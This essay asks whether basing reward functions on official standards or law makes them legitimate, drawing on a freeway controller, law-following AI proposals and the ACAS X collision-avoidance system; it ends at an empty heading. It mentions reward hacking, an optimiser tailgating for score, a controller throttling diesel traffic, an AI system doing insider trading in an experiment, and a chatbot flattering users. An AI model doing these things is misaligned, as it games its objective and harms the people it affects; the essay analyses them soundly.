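# Do Official Standards Make a Reward Function Legitimate?

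## Reward terms, official standards and the case for linking them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The formula that calculates the reward is the reward function. Somebody has to write it, and whatever they leave out has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

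Engineers have applied the method to games, video recommendations, traffic and the cooling of data centres, and chatbot developers use a version of it to tune their models on people's ratings. In several of these fields, the formula affects people who had no part in choosing it. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) write that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy".

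A designer who wants a reward function to be legitimate might base it on official standards, which are limits or rules set by a legislature, a public agency or a recognised standards body. Designers have already written some of these, such as office comfort limits and traffic rules, into reward functions. Supporters of this approach expect the reward function to gain some of the standards' legitimacy. Whether it does depends partly on how the formula uses the limits, which a small example can illustrate.

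### A freeway controller

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form of documentation that designers would keep revising for as long as a learning system runs, recording what changed and why in a changelog. The paper, revised in 2023, includes several filled-in samples in its appendix. One covers a traffic controller at the exit from California State Route 24 onto Telegraph Avenue, where Oakland meets Berkeley. The controller is based on real simulation software, Project Flow, but Gilbert and colleagues made up the installation and eight months of official meetings about it to show how such a document would grow.

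In the scenario Caltrans, the state's transportation department, runs the controller. Connected automated cars that enter the stretch subscribe to it and receive recommendations about lane and acceleration. By driving smoothly they damp the stop-and-go waves that merging traffic sets off in the ordinary cars around them. The agent's reward at time t is

r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α × Σᵢ max[h_max − hᵢ(t), 0]

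Each of the three parts is a reward term. The first, v_des, is the desired speed of the traffic, 25 metres per second (90 km/h, or about 55 mph). The agent receives this constant at every 0.2-second step of the simulation, and a collision ends the run, so the agent receives no further reward after a crash.

The second term subtracts the difference between the desired speed and the actual speed v(t) of the traffic as a whole. The third concerns headway, the time gap in seconds between a subscribed vehicle and the one in front. If a vehicle's headway hᵢ falls below one second, the shortfall lowers the agent's score; at one second or more, the term is zero. (Gilbert and colleagues label the limit h_max, although it works as a minimum.) These two terms are penalties, meaning they can only lower the score. The weight α, which sets how much one reward term counts relative to the others, is 0.1.

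Suppose one car drives 0.8 seconds behind the next, which is 0.2 seconds too close. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The reward falls by the same amount if traffic runs at 24.98 m/s instead of 25. The weight therefore makes a full second of missing headway on one car equivalent to 0.1 m/s of speed, or about a third of a kilometre per hour. If closing up by 0.2 seconds allowed slow traffic as a whole to move 0.03 m/s faster, the agent would score better by tailgating, and training would encourage it to do so.

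Nearly all of this formula's protection against collisions comes from the first term, and very little from the headway term, although the headway term looks most like a safety rule. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward a little over two minutes away is worth half as much as one now. With that discount, perfect traffic from now on is worth at most 25 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 25,000, and an immediate crash forfeits all of it. Keeping one car 0.2 seconds too close for the entire run subtracts at most 20.

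A large enough gain from other reward terms can outweigh any penalty, but a hard constraint is a limit that the agent may not cross whatever it would gain. The sample has something like a hard constraint, since the controller can only recommend accelerations within fixed bounds. The cars keep local control and may not follow the recommendations exactly, so the bounds limit what the controller requests but not necessarily what happens on the road. To treat the one second of headway in the same way, a designer would forbid every action that brings a car closer than that, and α would drop out of the formula. With either design, a gap of 1.5 seconds scores no better on headway than a gap of 1.0, which gives an optimiser an incentive to settle right at the limit.

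### Where the one second came from

Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to list every metric in the reward signal and to say why they chose it and where the criteria came from. Their first example of a source is government agencies, followed by domain precedent, GitHub repositories and toy environments (simplified test problems). Another entry in the template covers the performance and safety standards the system has to meet and where those standards come from.

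The freeway sample contains little explanation of where its parameters come from. The one second and the 25 m/s are values for the simulated experiments, with no statute, agency rule or manual to support either. The only account of the parameters' origin is a single sentence stating that stakeholders agreed on them to suit the behaviour they wanted. The designers' performance standard was the average condition of the traffic before the controller was introduced.

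Official sources do appear elsewhere in the sample. State and federal records of past traffic behaviour helped determine how long a stretch of road to simulate, and a new ordinance or statute is listed among the events that should prompt a revision. Caltrans operates the controller, and the city departments of Oakland and Berkeley see the parameters regularly and can contest the system's performance every six weeks. So officials have at least a chance to object to the one second, though none of them issued it as a rule.

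In its *California Driver's Handbook*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) advises drivers to use a three-second rule for following distance. Automotive Fleet's *Advice on How to Avoid Tailgating* (2009), a trade magazine article, describes the counting method from that year's handbook. The driver starts counting three seconds when the vehicle ahead passes a sign, and is too close if they reach the sign before they finish. The rule therefore measures a gap in time, much like the headway in the formula.

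Other places advise more. Pennsylvania DMV's *Managing Space* recommends four seconds on a dry highway, and Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* recommends four in ideal driving conditions. Putting the figures into the freeway formula, with its weight unchanged, gives the following results.

| Source of the limit | Minimum headway | Distance at 25 m/s | Penalty for a car 0.8 s behind the next |
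|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway sample (Gilbert and colleagues) | 1 s | 25 m | 0.02 |
| California DMV | 3 s | 75 m | 0.22 |
| Pennsylvania DMV, Manitoba Public Insurance | 4 s | 100 m | 0.32 |

Using the California figure would make the penalty for the same driving eleven times as large without changing its weight. The advice gives no basis for deciding whether a missing second of headway should count as much as 0.1 m/s of speed or 1 m/s, so a designer who adopts the limit still has to find that trade-off elsewhere.

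The two figures also serve different ends. The California DMV wants human drivers to have time to react when the car in front brakes suddenly. Gilbert and colleagues mention safe following distances too, but they justify the penalty by saying that short headways trigger stop-and-go waves. Longer headways also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car were five metres long and travelled at 25 m/s, a lane would carry 3,000 cars an hour with one-second gaps and about 1,125 with three-second gaps. The shorter gap clearly suits a controller meant to keep traffic flowing, so it is fair to ask who chose it.

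### What the formula left out

Unlike the one-second figure, the source of the trouble in the scenario was never written into the reward. The controller interfered with the driving of diesel vehicles near the exit, and fewer of them got through. Gilbert and colleagues call this interference "behavior throttling". No reward term distinguished one kind of vehicle from another, so slowing the diesel traffic affected the agent's reward only through overall speed and headway.

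In their list of known failures, Gilbert and colleagues credit citizen complaints with bringing the problem to notice, but in their changelog Caltrans officials report the throttling to the two cities earlier, on 1 April 2021. The parties add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics, which people monitor but which do not affect the agent's reward. They leave the reward unchanged because accidents and driver complaints have not risen. At the May meeting, officials note a significant decline in diesel traffic on the off-ramp. In June, many complaints arrive about diesel vehicles on residential streets around Emeryville, just to the west, with much more noise and slightly dirtier air. The cities call an emergency meeting only after these complaints, then record the throttling as a known failure and set up a taskforce. At the last entry, two remedies are still under consideration,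 an ordinance to keep diesel vehicles off those streets or a change to the training environment.

The episode is a plausible account of how such things happen, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often they do. Officials knew about the throttling for ten weeks and acted when residents who had never used the controller objected to its effects. An official headway limit would have made no difference, because no rule about following distance covers which vehicles get through an exit.

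### Kinds of official standard

The word "standard" covers rules of very different force. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, often in general terms. Agencies fill in the detail by issuing rules, which are binding requirements made under powers the legislature gave them. Exact numbers often first appear in these rules. Administrative law governs this work and, as Gilbert and colleagues stress in the white paper, requires agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions.

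Advice from an agency ranks below both. California DMV (2025) describes its handbook as a summary of laws and regulations, but it presents the three-second rule as a recommendation for avoiding collisions. The rule is official in that a public agency endorses it, but calling it law would be an overstatement.

A committee at a private standards body agrees on the text of a consensus standard. Its members are interested parties, such as manufacturers, engineers and perhaps some officials and consumer groups. Following the standard is voluntary, although customers and insurers may insist on it. The standard can be much more technically detailed than a statute, but voters don't choose the people who write it.

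A consensus standard is adopted by law when a legislature or agency refers to it in a binding rule. The National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit body, writes the National Electrical Code, but the duty to follow it comes from the American states and cities that make it compulsory for wiring in buildings. The European Union has an intermediate arrangement, the presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets certain voluntary standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover unless someone shows otherwise.

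### Other places to find a reward term

Designers can also write reward functions without official standards, probably most often by relying on their own judgment. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that even experienced practitioners commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and that the results still suffer from redundant terms and reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without serving its purpose. The white paper gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for getting closer to the far side of a maze and learns to go around the maze instead of through it.

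Designers can look for such faults by removing reward terms one at a time and watching what changes. Gilbert and colleagues recommend this in the white paper, but warn that several workable definitions of the reward may remain. Choosing among those definitions is no longer a technical decision.

User preferences are a second source. Another sample in Gilbert and colleagues' appendix describes MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota that ranks films by 0.9 times a predicted user rating score plus 0.1 times a recent popularity score. The justification for that blend is evidence that it made users more satisfied. Chatbot developers do something similar on a larger scale when they train on people's judgments of answers. Relying on user preferences works best where the users are the people the system affects, which was not the case for the residents of Emeryville.

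Shi and Knox offer a more formal method, in which a designer derives objectives from the task. The designer lists what the system should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both come down to minimising time. The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds, or peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions. Some measurements already account for others, so an algorithm picks the lowest-cost set that covers them all.

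The last step is to set the weights by comparing pairs of hypothetical outcomes. The freeway formula shows how one comparison narrows the range for a weight. In outcome A, traffic runs 1 m/s below the desired speed and every headway is long enough, for a score of 25 − 1 = 24. In outcome B, traffic runs at the desired speed but ten cars are each half a second too close, a total shortfall of five seconds, for a score of 25 − 5α. Preferring A means that 24 > 25 − 5α, so α must be above 0.2. At the sample's value of 0.1, B scores higher, at 24.5. More comparisons narrow the range further, and Shi and Knox choose them so that the answers cannot contradict one another.

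The procedure makes the exchange rate explicit, which a driver's manual does not. But a person or group must answer the questions, and Shi and Knox leave open who that should be, though they mention a human expert as one possibility. A designer could also combine sources, for example by taking the limit from an official manual and the weight from a panel of residents.

### Three claims and four objections

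In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues come close to arguing for official standards. They want design choices to be "backed up by standards" and usable in court, and they want agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Transportation to guide the critical criteria. They object to letting whoever designs the fleet define good driving, because that would displace political argument about what counts as a good outcome. In the long run, they would like public authorities to certify algorithm designers much as they certify civil engineers.

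The main proposed instrument is documentation, in the form of reward reports. These would let third parties audit a design, injured people contest it in litigation and stakeholders affirm it. Much of the legal benefit would go to claimants. Where the law requires negligence, a designer is at fault only for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, and a record of the risks and rejected alternatives makes it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable. Under strict liability, the producer is liable for the harm regardless of intent.

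A documented reward can still contain any number. The case for official standards also addresses where the number should come from, and it consists of three claims.

The claim of democratic authority is that a limit set by a body accountable to the people it governs has a legitimacy that an engineer's private choice lacks, even if the engineer's limit is better.

Linking a reward term to an official limit is said to make a system auditable, because an outsider can look up the limit, compare it with the reward term and check the system's behaviour against it. The outsider can then judge the system by a standard that its designer did not set.

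The claim of legal defensibility is that a designer who followed an official standard can cite it if a court or regulator questions the design.

Critics have four objections. One is that standards are negotiated compromises, so the number in a standard may reflect what the parties could accept, and their relative strength, more than what is safe or fair.

Standards also lag behind technology. Committees and legislatures take years to write them, so a limit that suits human drivers or older machines may be wrong for a new kind of system.

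Standards also differ between jurisdictions, as with the three seconds in California and the four in Pennsylvania. A designer whose product crosses borders has to choose one standard or build several versions.

Finally, the people who wrote the standards had in mind drivers, builders and firms with many other things to attend to. Training, by contrast, applies optimisation pressure, a sustained search for whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the writers never thought to exclude.

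## The proposal to take AI conduct rules from democratically made law

Legal scholars have developed the claim of democratic authority furthest. They argue that the rules of conduct for a capable system should come from law that a democracy has already made, rather than from the company that builds the system. Most of them have chatbots and AI agents in mind, not traffic controllers.

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) is an early and ambitious version of this proposal. Nay starts from the fact that the people who develop AI are distant from the people it affects. Companies have offered to build "ethics" into their systems, but nobody has settled whose ethics, or who gets a say. Combining a whole society's views requires deciding whose views count, how to find them out and how to merge them. Democracies already have working answers to these questions in their elections, legislatures and courts.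 Nay therefore wants public law to be the main source of the values that AI systems follow, with moral philosophy in a supporting role.

Nay's objections to relying on moral philosophy are mostly about procedure. Philosophers have no single theory precise enough to build from, no agreed way to test a theory and no settled precedents. They also have no way to bring the public to accept a theory, or to revise it as attitudes change. Legislatures and courts provide all of these for law, at least roughly. Nay's last reason is commercial, since companies want to avoid liability and are therefore more likely to deploy a system that follows the law.

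Nay suggests that a researcher could derive a reward function from law by treating the drafting and amendment of a statute as a sequence of decisions, then inferring the reward that the citizens were implicitly pursuing. The idea is speculative. In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) notes that in this kind of inference, many different reward functions can explain the same record of behaviour.

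In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect companies to build AI agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. They worry that an agent that was simply loyal, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law for any user who wanted it to. Developers can add values of their own as a check, but that causes problems too. In early 2024, many critics concluded that Google's staff had built their own politics into the Gemini image generator, after it drew racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races.

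O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want a check that restrains an agent more than loyalty does and is more legitimate than a developer's values. They think law meets both conditions, at least in a republic, though they grant that its moral legitimacy is imperfect. They also want legislatures to impose legal duties directly on AI agents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation, because agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

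More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list three advantages of law over morality besides legitimacy. Law comes from a small set of recognised sources, its prohibitions are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

### What law offers over a company's own rules

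The fullest statement of the proposal so far is *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe co-wrote. It compares law with the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers use such documents to judge a model's answers during training, so the documents affect what the model learns to do.

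Much of the comparison concerns how the rules are made. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on an agency's draft rules and serve on juries, but few people outside a company have any say in its specification. Courts and agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions, which makes those decisions easier to challenge. Judges also have established methods for weighing one value against another, but Claude's original constitution contained conflicting values and little guidance on resolving the conflicts. Anthropic tried to provide more guidance in the revised version.

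Law is also far more detailed. Courts have long tested legal rules in real disputes, and the resulting case law shows how each rule applies in awkward situations. By contrast, Kolt and colleagues found that a model gets only a few short scenarios for a principle like "uphold fairness".

Anthropic based some principles in Claude's original constitution on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted, and others on Apple's terms of service, a company's contract with its customers. A reader who saw only the finished list could easily miss that the principles came from such different sources.

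Kolt and colleagues compare lawmaking as it works "ideally" or "in principle" with company documents as they are, which is a little lopsided. A hurried bill that lobbyists helped draft might look no better than a specification that a company opened to public comment, though voters can remove the legislators who passed the bill.

Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law, and they call it a "lower bound". They consider obeying the law necessary but not sufficient for a safe and ethical system, because legislators leave large parts of life unregulated and write only a small subset of a community's values into law. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may harm them without breaking any rule.

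They also worry that law can be too strict. Courts sometimes excuse a person who broke a rule out of necessity, and some acts of civil disobedience were morally right. A good agent should therefore occasionally go below the lower bound that law sets, and a designer who codes that bound as absolute will get some cases wrong.

A designer who accepts all this still has several choices to make before building any law into the system. The table lists those that Kolt and colleagues leave open, using the freeway controller described earlier as an example.

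| Choice | Options in Kolt and colleagues | What it could mean for the freeway controller |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the system or its servers operate; where the developer, deployer or user is | California's three seconds, or four if the developer's home is Pennsylvania |
| Area of law | Private law, such as tort; public law, such as criminal law | A duty of care to other drivers, or the traffic code |
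| Interpretation | By the wording of the rule, or by its purpose | Whether advice meant for human reaction times covers automated cars |
| Level of assurance | A probability of compliance, or a formal guarantee | Enough headway 99% of the time, or always |
| Enforcement | Technical measures, or legal sanctions | Blocking an acceleration, or fining the operator |

### The argument, premise by premise

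Applied to a reward function, the authority claim can be set out in four steps.

1. A legitimate body set the rule.
2. The designer defers to that rule instead of inventing one.
3. Whoever defers to a legitimate body's rule acts with that body's authority.
4. So the reward function inherits the body's authority.

Supporters rarely state the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

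**Premise 1.** Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to democracies under the rule of law, but official standards also come from private committees and unelected governments. Democracies also pass unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide, but they find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority that lacks the political power to change it. If designers decide which laws are too unjust to follow, they again rely on their own judgment, and Kolt and colleagues warn that this could erode the rule of law. One response they consider is to fall back on international human rights law. That would help with slavery, but probably not with most tax rules or with traffic rules about following distance.

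Supporters can reply that law only has to be more legitimate than the alternative. People who dislike a law can complain to their representatives, as Nay points out, but they can't do that about a theory a developer has picked. I think this reply works when comparing a statute with a company's private document, but less well when the official source is itself a private committee.

A designer who picks the jurisdiction, the area of law and the method of interpretation is deferring to rules they partly chose. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop report that following the law requires explicit design decisions about interpretation and values. For example, some legal rules divide benefits between consumers and companies, and someone has to decide how the system should handle those trade-offs.

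The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the standard. If the weight is low, the freeway controller will disregard California's three-second following distance whenever tailgating speeds up traffic enough.

O'Keefe and colleagues have a good reply to this. They treat law as a hard side constraint, so the agent pursues its user's goals only within legal limits and the designer has no weight to choose. Their proposal for direct legal duties would also move some of the selection from the designer to the legislature, which could say which rules bind which systems. Until it does, the designer still chooses. Kolt and colleagues would have companies disclose choices such as the jurisdiction. Disclosure would let outsiders object but would not give them a vote.

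Legislators write rules for people and expect people to break some of them. They rely on police officers, prosecutors and judges to let some breaches go. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an automated car that obeys every traffic law, including the speed limit during a medical emergency. The public accepts the speed limit partly because it expects some leniency in such cases, and that leniency is lost when a designer copies only the number into a reward function.

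Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed a similar problem with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Authorities enforce it selectively. Automated monitoring of the whole internet could enforce provisions that they rarely use, and do so more aggressively than legislators intended. Scale can also make harmless conduct harmful. A trading tactic that does no damage when one person uses it might disrupt a market if thousands of agents learned it.

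An optimiser may also learn to exploit loopholes, satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems in accepted methods of legal interpretation, which rule out absurd readings, and testing them in situations that benchmarks miss. They also raise the possibility of a system that adopts what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, meaning that it treats the law as a standard for its own conduct and not merely as a source of penalties. These are research proposals, and Kolt and colleagues describe weak legal reasoning as a main bottleneck. The proposals also apply only to systems that can read, and a headway penalty is a line of arithmetic that cannot interpret the purpose of a rule.

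A rule taken from law can also lose its democratic authority when the legislature amends the statute. Nay expects law-informed systems to stay in step with the latest law automatically, but a trained model keeps following the old rule until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

Even if all three premises hold for one limit, the authority covers only that limit. In the freeway formula, most of the reward comes from traffic speed, but no statute makes traffic speed the road's purpose. A legal minimum restricts how the designer may pursue a goal that came from somewhere else. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than step 4, which is that the designer did not invent the limit and the public has a way to change it.

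### Compromise, participation and results

Nay admits that law reflects the structure of political power and is not a perfect summary of what citizens want. Critics can use this admission against premise 1. If a limit is simply the most that the strongest party would accept, it is hard to see why deferring to it would make anything legitimate.

Political philosophers disagree about how much authority a compromise can have. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls describes a modus vivendi, a bare truce between opposed groups that resembles a treaty between states with conflicting aims. Each side keeps to the terms while the balance of power makes that worthwhile, and would pursue its own aims at the other's expense if the balance shifted. An official limit of this kind reflects bargaining power. A designer might have prudent reasons to follow it, but doing so would not give the design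 moral standing.

Jürgen Habermas views compromise more favorably in *Between Facts and Norms* (English translation, 1996). He accepts that lawmakers often bargain because their interests conflict and neither side can persuade the other. The result can still be legitimate if the bargaining was fair, which requires that everyone with an interest could take part and had an equal opportunity to exert pressure. He also requires the deal itself to be better for all parties than no deal, to leave no room for free riders and to exploit nobody by taking more from them than they get back.

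If carmakers want a minimum headway of one second, safety campaigners want three, and a committee settles on two, being the midpoint does not make that figure safe. For Habermas, both sides could still have good reason to accept it, provided that neither dominated the talks and the other people affected were represented. The residents of Emeryville in the freeway scenario could easily be left out. A designer who cites the committee's authority therefore needs to know who took part, since parliaments and technical committees differ greatly in whom they include.

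Compromises also tend to come as packages. The campaigners might have accepted two seconds because the carmakers agreed to publish their crash data. A designer who uses the two seconds but ignores the duty to publish adopts the carmakers' gain without the concession they made in return. So even if the whole bargain was fair, its fairness gives little support to using one number from it alone.

Supporters of official standards often conflate two kinds of legitimacy that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect the will of the people, and output legitimacy when they solve people's problems effectively. A decision can have one without the other, as when an elected assembly passes a popular rule that does not work, or an expert agency that few voters have heard of writes one that saves many lives.

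A rule can be legitimate because the public had a say in it or because it produces good results. When a designer puts the rule into a reward function, it remains true that the public had a say, but only about the uses people had in mind at the time. The designer also has to show again that the rule produces good results. For example, a three-second gap between cars gives a human driver time to react, but the designer would need new evidence that it is the right gap for cars that react faster or communicate with one another.

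Scharpf's output legitimacy comes from good results, whoever produces them. If a company's own limit prevented more crashes than the official one, it would have more output legitimacy. Several of the advantages that Kolt and colleagues claim for law, such as its detail and its capacity to adapt, are also of this kind. A company could in principle match them, but it would find it much harder to match the input legitimacy that elections provide.

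### From a written rule to a training signal

A designer who has chosen a law and has good grounds for deferring to it must still turn the text into something a learning system can train on. How hard this is depends heavily on the type of law. Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, sorts laws by what a reinforcement learning system would need in order to obey them.

| Type of law | Example | What the system needs to track |
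|---|---|---|
| Simple limit on a state | Driving below 30 mph in town | The present situation |
| Limit on causing a state | The UK ban on trading algorithms creating or contributing to disorderly markets | Whether its own actions caused the situation |
| Limit on conduct | Careless driving | A sequence of actions |
| Conduct with a result | Causing death by careless driving | The actions and what they led to |
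| Incomplete offence | Attempted murder | What was likely to happen next |
| Offence of intent | Placing market orders with the intent to cancel them | The purpose of an action |

The freeway headway limit belongs in the top row, as do most of the constraints that researchers on safe reinforcement learning had studied when Ashton wrote. A reward term can usually handle such a limit because a formula can compare a measured number with a fixed one. Further down the table, the system needs information beyond the present situation, including a memory of what it has done and a model of what its actions cause. For the last row, it also needs a mathematical definition of intent, a term that lawyers have deliberately left undefined.

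Researchers often write legal and safety limits as a constrained optimisation problem. The system looks for the behaviour that achieves

maximum E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for each rule i

Here R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, γ discounts later steps, and Cᵢ is a separate cost the system incurs when it breaks rule i. The designer sets dᵢ, the limit on the total cost for rule i. E is the expected value, or the average over many runs.

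Because the limit applies to the average cost, a system with a budget of 5 would pass if it incurred a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and none in the others. A court would be unlikely to excuse that one run because of the other nine. Statutes do not specify a budget, so the designer has to choose one. A budget of zero rules out every breach, provided that costs cannot be negative, but in an unpredictable environment there may be no behaviour that meets it.

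Ashton also describes shields, programs that check each proposed action and block the illegal ones. A shield is closer to a hard constraint, but it takes a lot of computing power. When it is uncertain whether an action is illegal, someone still has to decide how high the probability must be for the shield to block it.

O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made much of this translation unnecessary, since a model can read a statute in ordinary English. Developers still need a way to reward a model for obeying what it reads. *ArGen* (Madan, 2025) describes a method that uses other language models as judges. Its example is MedGuide-AI, a medical information assistant. The judges score each answer for safety, for staying within the assistant's medical role, and for helpfulness, which covers clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy.

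A separate policy layer holds explicit rules written as code. Madan modelled it on Open Policy Agent, a tool that software companies use to enforce rules across their systems. Such tools normally check a system while it is running, but ArGen feeds the results of the checks into the reward during training so that the model learns to comply. Rules applied this way are penalties rather than hard constraints.

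The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares answers with one another. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a total score. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the spread of the scores, and makes above-average answers more likely.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights, even when the written rule about the assistant's role stays the same. Someone asks MedGuide-AI which shares to buy. One answer gives a confident tip and scores 0 for staying in role, 0.9 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. Another politely declines and scores 1, 1 and 0.4. If the three scores count equally, the refusal gets 0.8 and the tip 0.6. If helpfulness counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the tip gets 0.72 and the refusal 0.64. With only these two answers in the group, training would push equally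 hard toward the higher-scoring answer in either case, because dividing by the spread of the scores removes the size of the gap.

Madan reports that the trained assistant improved on the baseline by 70.9% in keeping to its medical role. This is evidence that a written principle can shape a model's behaviour, but not that a model will obey law, because no public body wrote the principles. Madan derived them from Dharmic ethics, using texts such as the Bhagavad Gita, to show that the framework could handle a specific cultural tradition. The same framework could encode a regulation, as Madan intends. An auditor could read the rules in the code in either case, so a reward can be auditable without any democratic authority.

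Tests of whether language models obey actual laws are at an early stage. Most legal tests measure skill, and models have improved quickly on them. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe a study of how people and models judge negligence. Both human jurors and models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, contrary to what most legal scholars recommend.

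A model that can recognise negligence may still act negligently. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which an AI system engaged in insider trading, and they list several newer benchmarks that test compliance directly, some of them limited to narrow areas such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's AI Act. They also want tests in which agents carry out whole tasks, such as building a website without copying protected material, because a model that gives the right legal answer in conversation may not act on it during a task.

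## An aircraft collision-avoidance reward approved by a standards committee

Aviation authorities have long tested how safety systems behave before letting pilots rely on them. In September 2018, a standards body accepted one whose behaviour came from a reward function, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). It instructs airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft is about to come too close. Its designers chose the penalties in the reward function themselves, then adjusted them until the resulting behaviour satisfied the regulators, pilots and manufacturers who had to accept the system.

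ACAS X is the planned successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces TCAS to two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. The collisions killed 226 people and led Congress to require an on-board system.

TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it compares a climb with a descent and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then issues the mildest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". This instruction is called a resolution advisory.

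The engineers who built TCAS added many rules to these steps to allow for inaccurate sensors and unpredictable pilots. By 2010, nobody could give the reasons for some of these rules. Changing one could also have hard-to-predict effects on the collision risk or the number of alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

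### An encounter as a reward problem

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process. In such a model, the situation changes in steps, and each step can bring a reward or a penalty. The next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance.

In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. The action is to issue an advisory or stay silent. The outcome is partly random because the other aircraft may change its vertical speed without warning and pilots take varying times to respond.

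By far the largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically. The system also receives small penalties for issuing an advisory, strengthening one or reversing its direction.

The definition of a near mid-air collision predates ACAS X and reflects the usual size of crewed aircraft. Fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The definition stands in for a collision and lets engineers simulate each aircraft as a point. It is the closest thing in the reward to an official limit, but it gives no guidance on how heavily to penalise an alert.

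The reward penalizes alerts to keep the system from issuing too many. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, a developer named Castle explains that a system could be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots all the time, but that it also has to suit normal operations. TCAS, an earlier system, alerts so frequently on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often suppress its advisories, as Smith (2013) notes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*.

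To find the best advisory for every state, the designers calculate the value of each option. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, give the formula as

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)

R and γ are the reward and the discount, as in the earlier formula for legal limits, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The last part of the formula assumes that the system makes the best available choice from then on. A computer starts from the moment of potential collision and works backward until it has a value for every action in every state.

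In 2012, this computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In the air, the system estimates its state once a second and looks up the option with the best value. The method is strictly planning, not reinforcement learning, because the computer starts with a model of the encounter instead of learning by trial and error. But the reward function serves the same purpose in both and raises the same question of how to set the weights.

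The penalty weights determine when the system alerts a pilot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, and the system must choose now. If it stays silent, the chance of a near collision is 2%, so the expected penalty is 0.02. If it alerts, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so it alerts. If the designer doubles the penalty for an alert to 0.02, the expected penalty for alerting rises to 0.025 and the system stays silent, even though silence makes a near collision four times as likely. The alert penalty divided by the near-collision penalty is the smallest reduction in risk for which the system will alert the pilot.

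Some of the behaviour this reward produces looks like a fault to anyone who doesn't know the reward. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted, the best choice with fewer than five seconds to a potential collision is not to issue an alert. By then, neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision, so an alert would only add a penalty.

### Fifteen months of tuning

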